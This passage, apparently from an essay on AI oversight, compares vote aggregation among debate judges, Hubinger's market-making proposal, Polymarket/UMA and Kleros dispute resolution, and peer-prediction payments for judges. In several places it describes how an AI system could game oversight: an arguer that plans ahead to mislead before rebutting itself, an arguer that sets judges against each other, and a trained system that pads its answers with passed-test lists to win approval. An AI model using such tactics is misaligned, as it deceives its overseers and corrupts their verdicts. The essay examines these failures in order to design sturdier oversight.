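To compare accuracy, suppose each reviewer is right about each part 80% of the time and all errors are independent. The table gives the chance that three reviewers reach the right verdict on the program.

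| Truth | Vote on each part | Vote on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts hold | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| One part fails | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Both parts fail | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Voting on the parts accepts more good programs than voting on the whole, and slightly more bad ones. The difference grows when reviewers are weaker. If each reviewer is right about a part 70% of the time, each has only a 49% chance of accepting a good program, because they must get both parts right. By Condorcet's theorem, adding reviewers then makes a vote on the whole less likely to accept a good program, while votes on the parts become more accurate.

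Voting on parts can still give a badly wrong result when reviewers attribute the same fault to different parts. Suppose the customer wanted the program to delete old records, the specification is vague about this, and the code keeps them. The second reviewer thinks the specification left deletion out, while the third thinks the specification implies deletion and the code fails to do it. Both know that the program doesn't do what the customer wanted, but it would pass a vote on each part. One reader's comment on the summary of Pettit's work makes a similar point about judges who reject a legal claim for different reasons.

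Recursive debate is vulnerable to this because people judge only the last disputed part. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater could use a term in different senses in different parts of an argument, and that judges who see only one part might not notice. A developer could also have some judges rule on the whole question, at least when the task is small enough. If their verdict contradicts the votes on the parts, the developer should ask the judges who rejected the whole what fault they found.

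### Where extra judges help most

Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict 89.6% of the time. That may be good enough for a single question. But if a conclusion depends on ten parts, the chance that the panel gets all of them right is 0.896¹⁰, or 33%. Enlarging every panel is an expensive remedy:

| Judges per part | Total votes | One part right | All ten parts right |
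|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80.0% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 30 | 89.6% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 50 | 94.2% | 55.1% |
| 9 | 90 | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| 15 | 150 | 99.6% | 95.8% |

Changing the argument can help more than adding judges. Suppose all ten parts are true and any seven of them are enough to support the conclusion. Three judges per part then reach the right conclusion 98.5% of the time, because up to three wrong verdicts do no harm. Tolerating a few wrong verdicts is the practical benefit of stability. A developer could encourage it by rewarding debaters for offering several independent reasons for a claim instead of one long chain of reasoning.

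When every part is essential, extra judges should go to the parts where verdicts are least reliable. If a panel is 99% reliable on each of nine parts and a single judge is 70% reliable on the tenth, all ten verdicts are right 64% of the time. Adding four judges to the tenth part raises that to 76%, while making the other nine verdicts perfect would raise it only to 70%.

A debate can further narrow down what the judges need to check, because the opponent points to the disputed part. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a judge has to read if one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other identifies an error. For a million steps, the judge needs about 23 bits of information, 20 to identify the disputed step and three to check it. If a developer moved all 30 votes from the ten-part example to the one disputed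 part, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time, provided the judges' errors were independent. This relies on the opponent being able to find the flaw, because otherwise the extra judges will be checking a part that was already correct.

Repeated debates also need protection against false alarms. In Li and colleagues' protocol, one proven lie defeats Alice. If a single judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of at least one wrong rejection over 190 debates. If a majority of five judges decides each final claim, that chance falls to about 0.2%. To use fewer votes, the developer can have one judge rule first and ask the other four to vote only on claims that the first rejects. With an honest Alice, this would add about eight votes over the 190 debates.

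## Markets that forecast or settle a divided verdict

Market making trains a model to predict judges' verdicts, as traders on a prediction market bet on an election. Like a reward model, this saves the judges' time. Someone still has to decide which forecasts were right, and when judges disagree, the rule for settling the verdict determines what the model learns to predict.

### How market making works

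Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed this as an alternative to debate. It uses two models, a forecaster and an arguer, and one human judge. For a yes-or-no question, training goes as follows:

1. The forecaster states the probability that the judge will answer yes at the end.
2. The arguer writes the argument that it expects to move the forecast furthest, in either direction.
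3. The forecaster reads the argument and revises its forecast.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until the forecast stops moving or they reach a set number of rounds.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and states a final probability, p*.

If p_t is the forecast in round t, the arguer's reward for that round is |p_{t+1} − p_t|, the distance its argument moved the forecast. A standard scoring rule gives the forecaster a loss of

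−p* ln p_t − (1 − p*) ln(1 − p_t),

which is smallest when p_t equals p*.

Suppose the forecaster starts with a 50% chance that the judge will call a patch safe. The arguer presents a long list of passed tests, the forecast rises to 80%, and the arguer earns a reward of 0.3. The arguer then points out that no test covers the code that handles passwords. The forecast falls to 20%, and the arguer earns another 0.6 for rebutting its own argument. A well-trained forecaster would already account for both arguments and start near 20%. The developer therefore keeps the forecaster after training and discards the arguer.

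The arguer must care only about the current round, which Hubinger calls being myopic. An arguer that planned ahead would present the misleading tests first, because that earns 0.9 in total, while revealing the gap immediately earns 0.3. Hubinger expects developers to find it easier to check whether an arguer plans across rounds than how far ahead a debater plans.

In debate, the judge hears the best case for each of two answers, while in market making the arguer can use any argument for any answer. If people find a false argument more convincing than its rebuttal, the forecaster will learn to predict their mistake. Hubinger suggests letting the arguer question earlier copies of itself, since it is rewarded for moving the forecast and exposing a lie would do that.

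One reader of Hubinger's market-making proposal objected that its judge has to reach the right conclusion herself, whereas a debate judge only has to say which of two arguments is better. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,000 numbers and each argument can show the sum of only two. Market making needs about 1,000 arguments, but a debate needs about ten steps, because the debaters can keep halving the part of the list in dispute. The arguments in market making could instead use the forecaster's own answers to smaller sums, but then the judge would be relying on answers she hadn't checked.

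### One forecast for five judges

Suppose a panel of five replaces the single judge, and its members finish with beliefs of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Their average is 0.60. Five judges who are each 60% sure have the same average, so a forecaster that predicts the average gives the same answer for a divided panel as for an undecided one. Scoring the forecast against each judge separately doesn't distinguish the two panels either, because the loss is linear in the judge's final belief p*, which makes the average of the five losses equal to the loss against the average belief.

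The arguer's reward and the stopping rule also fail to reflect the split, because both depend on the judges' average. If all five judges start at 0.60 and an argument moves three of them up to 0.90 and two down to 0.15, the average is still 0.60. The arguer receives no reward, and the process may stop just as the panel divides.

Forecasting the median belief would distinguish the two panels, whose medians are 0.90 and 0.60, but would ignore how strongly the two dissenters object. Hubinger's version for open-ended questions is more useful here because the forecaster assigns a probability to every answer the judge might write. With a panel, the forecaster could predict the belief of a randomly chosen member: 40% for 0.95, 20% for 0.9 and 40% for 0.1. However, an arguer rewarded for changing this whole distribution can also earn a reward by setting the judges against each other.

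Experiments have not yet addressed this problem. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) built a toy version without the training and showed that openly available models could play both roles. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 16 models on five sets of two-answer questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Two copies of one model played the forecaster and the arguer, and the forecaster also took the place of the judge. Each run stopped after ten forecasts, or once the last three were within 0.2 of each other.

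The forecaster's last answer was usually more accurate than its first. The average change in accuracy for each model family on each question set ranged from −1.0 to +10.0 points, and 13 of the 15 averages were positive. But accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 individual tests, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b each became less accurate on four of the five question sets.

Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to eight points more accurate than debate. But they prompted the models rather than training them, so the arguer could not learn which tricks move a forecast. Market making also used more computation than the first answer it was compared with. Their stopping rule is loose too, since it counts forecasts of 0.45, 0.52 and 0.60 as settled even though the answer has changed from no to yes.

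### What a price means

On a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a result. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, and traders care only about their average profit, its price is roughly the probability they assign to it. A company could let AI systems trade contracts on how a panel will rule, but it would first have to choose what counts as the result.

If traders are certain that five judges will vote 3–2 for release, a contract that pays $1 for a majority trades at $1.00. A contract that pays the share of votes in favour trades at $0.60. The table adds a contract that pays $1 if the panel is unanimous either way:

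| What traders expect | Majority | Vote share | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain 3–2 for release | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| A 60% chance of 5–0, otherwise 0–5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Five independent judges, each 60% likely to approve | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

The vote-share price is the same in all three rows, so the company would need at least two of these contracts to tell whether traders expect a split or just don't know which way a unanimous panel will vote.

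The choice of contract also affects what an AI trader learns. Once a trader knows that three of the five judges will approve, learning how the other two will vote is worthless on the majority contract, but each of those votes still changes the vote-share contract's payout by 20 cents. Traders therefore benefit from knowing the deciding judge in detail under the majority contract and from knowing all five under the vote-share contract.

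Traders who can also send arguments to the judges have a reason to change the result. A trader holding 1,000 contracts that each pay $1 if the majority votes yes gains $1,000 by turning a 2–3 vote into a 3–2 vote, but nothing by turning 4–1 into 5–0. If each contract instead pays $1 times the share of yes votes, either change gains the trader $200. Settling by vote share therefore reduces the most a trader can gain by swaying one judge, but lets the trader gain from swaying any of them.

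None of these contracts pays a trader for knowing whether the patch is safe. A trader that spots the gap in the tests but expects the panel to miss it makes money by betting on approval. A contract on whether the patch leaks data within a year would reward that knowledge, but the company can't wait a year.

### How Polymarket settles a dispute

Polymarket, a large prediction market, has a procedure for contested results. Its traders hold tokens that pay $1 if the outcome they represent is correct. Polymarket's *Resolution* describes how the site decides the correct outcome. Somebody proposes a result and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to post an equal bond and dispute it. After one dispute, somebody makes a new proposal. If someone disputes that one too, the question goes to the holders of a separate cryptocurrency called UMA. They have one or two days to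 discuss the evidence and about two more to vote.

The winner of a dispute gets their own bond back and half of the loser's. A disputer gains $375 or loses $750, and so needs a two-thirds chance of winning to break even on the bonds alone. Someone who also holds 10,000 tokens on the other outcome needs only a 7% chance. The people with the most at stake are therefore the most likely to check a proposal and to raise a weak objection.

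An oversight protocol could work the same way, with a panel voting only if somebody disputes the AI system's answer. Unlike escalation after a split vote, this can catch an error that would have fooled every judge, as long as one outsider notices it in time.

UMA's voters get one vote for each token they have committed. According to UMA's documentation, a result needs at least 5 million tokens' worth of votes and must also reach a threshold of agreement. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how such markets work, puts that threshold at 65% of the votes. A vote that misses either requirement moves to another round, up to four times according to Polymarket Guide, a handbook for traders. A 60–40 split would therefore send the question back to largely the same voters, with no new evidence unless somebody supplies it.

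Current markets mostly pay all or nothing, even when the vote on the outcome is split. Polymarket pays 50 cents on every token only if voters decide that neither outcome applies, which is rare. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions two research designs that would pay fractional amounts based on several people's reports.

The procedure has also become less open. Polymarket's documentation says anyone can propose an outcome, but The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports that in August 2025 UMA restricted proposals to an initial list of 37 approved addresses. The list included employees of Polymarket and of the company behind UMA, along with users whose earlier proposals had been over 95% accurate.

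### Voters with money on the result

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market with about $7 million in trades on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. According to Liu, Yang and colleagues, somebody proposed settling it as "yes" when no qualifying agreement existed. Another user disputed the proposal, but UMA's voters accepted it. *SoK* uses the case to explain how large holders can influence others. Voters gain by agreeing with the majority, so if a few large holders visibly back a wrong answer early, smaller holders may be afraid to vote for the truth.

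A larger dispute three months later was about the meaning of a word. Traders had bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025, and total trading reached $242 million. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of three UMA votes:

| Dispute | Leading answer | Share | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | No suit yet | 92.74% | 7.26% |
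| 30 June | No suit yet | 93.76% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | No suit | 93.25% | 5.44% |

The market settled on "no" on 8 July. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* quotes an angry trader who said that reputable news outlets had supported "yes" and that large UMA holders had manipulated the result. But UMA had decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, so its voters may simply have been consistent.

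The 93% doesn't settle that argument, because it is a share of tokens rather than people, and the voters could read each other's arguments and had a financial reason to agree. Clearer rules, written before trading began, would have helped more than another vote.

Neither set of results shows how many voters had bets of their own. In 2026, the Wall Street Journal tried to find out by tracing accounts. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct stake in the outcome. The ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes. One voter, known as Scout, admitted that he regularly ruled on markets in which he had bets, and argued that voters without a stake would not understand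 the questions.

A stake doesn't prove that anybody voted dishonestly, and some of these voters would have reached the same verdict without one. Few bets go to a vote, too. A Polymarket spokeswoman quoted in Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* said that 0.2% go to UMA. But those are the bets people disagree about, and in April 2026 UMA's voters settled 230 contracts with over $1 billion in trades, according to Outlook Money.

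Cheating can be profitable because tokens on the losing side cost almost nothing once the true outcome is clear. Somebody who buys a million of them at 2 cents each and then swings the vote to that side turns $20,000 into $1 million. Liu, Yang and colleagues point out that UMA has no independent check on the final vote, because the winning answer counts as correct by definition. A successful attacker is therefore in the majority, and any penalty for voting with the minority falls on the honest voters.

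They propose letting anyone who posts a bond appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the tokens of people who voted for a false result. To deter an attack, those tokens must be worth at least as much as the attacker could gain. This works for false statements of fact, but it would be a bad way to handle the suit market, where the reviewer would be punishing people for how they read a word.

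Polymarket has overruled UMA at least once. In 2024, UMA's voters decided overwhelmingly that the evidence did not show Barron Trump's involvement in the DJT cryptocurrency. UMA's founder told DL News that "no" was the least bad answer to an ambiguous question. Polymarket announced that the decision was wrong and refunded people who had bet on "yes", according to Definalist's *outcome of the polymarket is determined by the votes of UMA voters*. The refund may have been fair, but it shows that Polymarket had the final say.

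In AI oversight, a judge can have a stake without placing a bet. If two of the five programmers will get a bonus when the patch ships on time, they resemble the UMA voters who rule on contracts they have bet on. The company should replace them on the panel, or at least record the conflict.

### Juries that grow on appeal

Kleros, an online arbitration service, also pays people to vote on disputes, but it starts with a small jury and uses a larger one if a party appeals. The number of jurors and the fees both grow exponentially with each appeal, according to a description of Kleros 2.0 on Nethermind's site, so most parties appeal rarely or never. If each appeal doubled the jury and added one juror, a jury of three would grow to 7, 15 and then 31. Bribing a majority would take two jurors at first and 16 after three appeals. The threat of an appeal gives some protection even in cases that end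 with three jurors, but not against errors that jurors share.

Kleros bases its payments on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. In an example from Oxford Law Blogs (2026), two people who have to meet in New York but can't communicate might both go to Times Square at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point. In SchellingCoin, a simple scheme described in Kleros's white paper, voters who disagree with the majority lose 10% of their coins. The hope is that voters will tell the truth because they expect everyone else to.

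Paying judges to match one another penalizes the minority on a split panel, whether or not it is right. Suppose each of five judges earns $1 for matching a randomly chosen colleague. After a 3–2 vote, each judge in the majority earns 50 cents on average and each dissenter earns 25, so the two programmers who distrust the tests would soon learn to approve patches.

### Paying judges when no truth will arrive

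Peer prediction is meant to reward honest answers by comparing judges' answers more carefully than simply paying them to agree. Suppose 90% of patches are safe, and each judge examines a patch separately and forms the right impression 80% of the time. A judge who gets a bad impression will still think the patch is probably safe, because most patches are. She expects only 38% of her colleagues to share her impression. If she earns $1 for matching one of them, she can expect to earn more by answering "safe" than by reporting her impression.

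One solution is to pay more for matching on a rare answer. Honest judges would say "safe" 74% of the time and "dangerous" 26% of the time. If f(a) is how often honest judges give answer a, the rule is:

payment = 1 / f(a) if a randomly chosen colleague also answers a, and 0 otherwise.

A match on "safe" now pays $1.35 and a match on "dangerous" $3.85. The table gives a judge's expected payment if her colleagues are honest:

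| Her impression | If she says "safe" | If she says "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1.06 | $0.83 |
| Dangerous | $0.83 | $1.48 |

Honesty is an equilibrium here, meaning that no judge can gain by lying if all the others tell the truth. For this to work, a judge must be more likely than usual to have an impression when a colleague has it. The judges and the developer must also agree on how common each impression is, and nobody can have some other, stronger reason to lie.

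Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, apply peer prediction to voters who may have bets of their own, and fund the payments with the market's fees. They derive conditions under which those voters will still vote honestly. The payment rule above gives a rough sense of how large the payments must be. Suppose a judge who thinks the patch is dangerous holds 100 vote-share contracts that pay up to $1 each. Changing her vote to "safe" raises the contracts' value by $20 but lowers her expected payments by only $0.65. The developer would have to multiply the payments by about 31 to keep her honest.

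#### When everyone coordinates

The main objection to peer prediction is that honesty is seldom the only equilibrium. If all the judges call every patch "dangerous", which they could do without reading any of them, each judge earns $3.85 per patch, compared with an average of $1.17 for honesty.

A developer can keep judges from profiting when they give the same answer every time by deducting from their pay for the agreement expected by chance. Two judges earn $1 if they agree about the same patch, and lose $1 if one judge's answer about a second patch matches the other's answer about a third. Judges who always say "dangerous" earn nothing. Honest judges agree about the same patch 68% of the time and about different patches 61.5% of the time, so they earn 6.5 cents on average. If examining a patch takes $10 worth of effort, the developer has to multiply the payments by more than 150 to make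 the effort worthwhile.

But judges can also coordinate on something that varies from patch to patch. Suppose they all say "safe" whenever the AI system supplies a long list of passed tests and "unsafe" otherwise, and half of the patches come with such a list. They always agree about the same patch and agree about different patches half the time, so they earn 50 cents, nearly eight times what honest judges earn. They can do this without conspiring if each notices that the others seem impressed by long lists. An AI system in training can then win their approval by writing longer lists.

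Asking judges to predict each other's votes, as the surprisingly popular rule does, gives a developer more to compare but doesn't rule out this kind of coordination. Test patches with known answers can expose it if some of the dangerous ones come with long lists.

#### Markets that settle themselves

A self-resolving market uses a later trader's forecast as the result. Traders take turns revising a probability, and the market closes at a random moment. The last trader gets a fixed fee, and that trader's forecast, r, determines everyone else's pay. Someone who moved the forecast from p to q earns

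r ln(q / p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

A trader who raised the forecast from 0.60 to 0.70 gains 0.066 if the last forecast is 0.80 and loses 0.067 if it is 0.50.

Honesty can be an equilibrium because your best guess at the last trader's forecast is your own current belief, provided that they will have all of your evidence and more, and that you both interpret evidence in the same way. This fails if the traders have different starting assumptions. It also fails if everyone expects the last trader to say 0.99 regardless of the evidence, because 0.99 is then the most profitable forecast for each of them.

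Hubinger's market making avoids this by comparing the forecast with a human judge's final belief. A developer who can't afford a human verdict on every case can ask people to judge a random one in fifty and pay forecasters only for those cases, at fifty times the rate. The average cost of the rewards is about the same as paying for every case, and if a person would give a patch a 20% chance of being safe, the most profitable forecast is 0.20. If the forecasters instead settled the other cases among themselves, the human verdicts would have little effect. Forecasters who expected each other to forecast 0.99 for that patch would profit most by forecasting 0.97.
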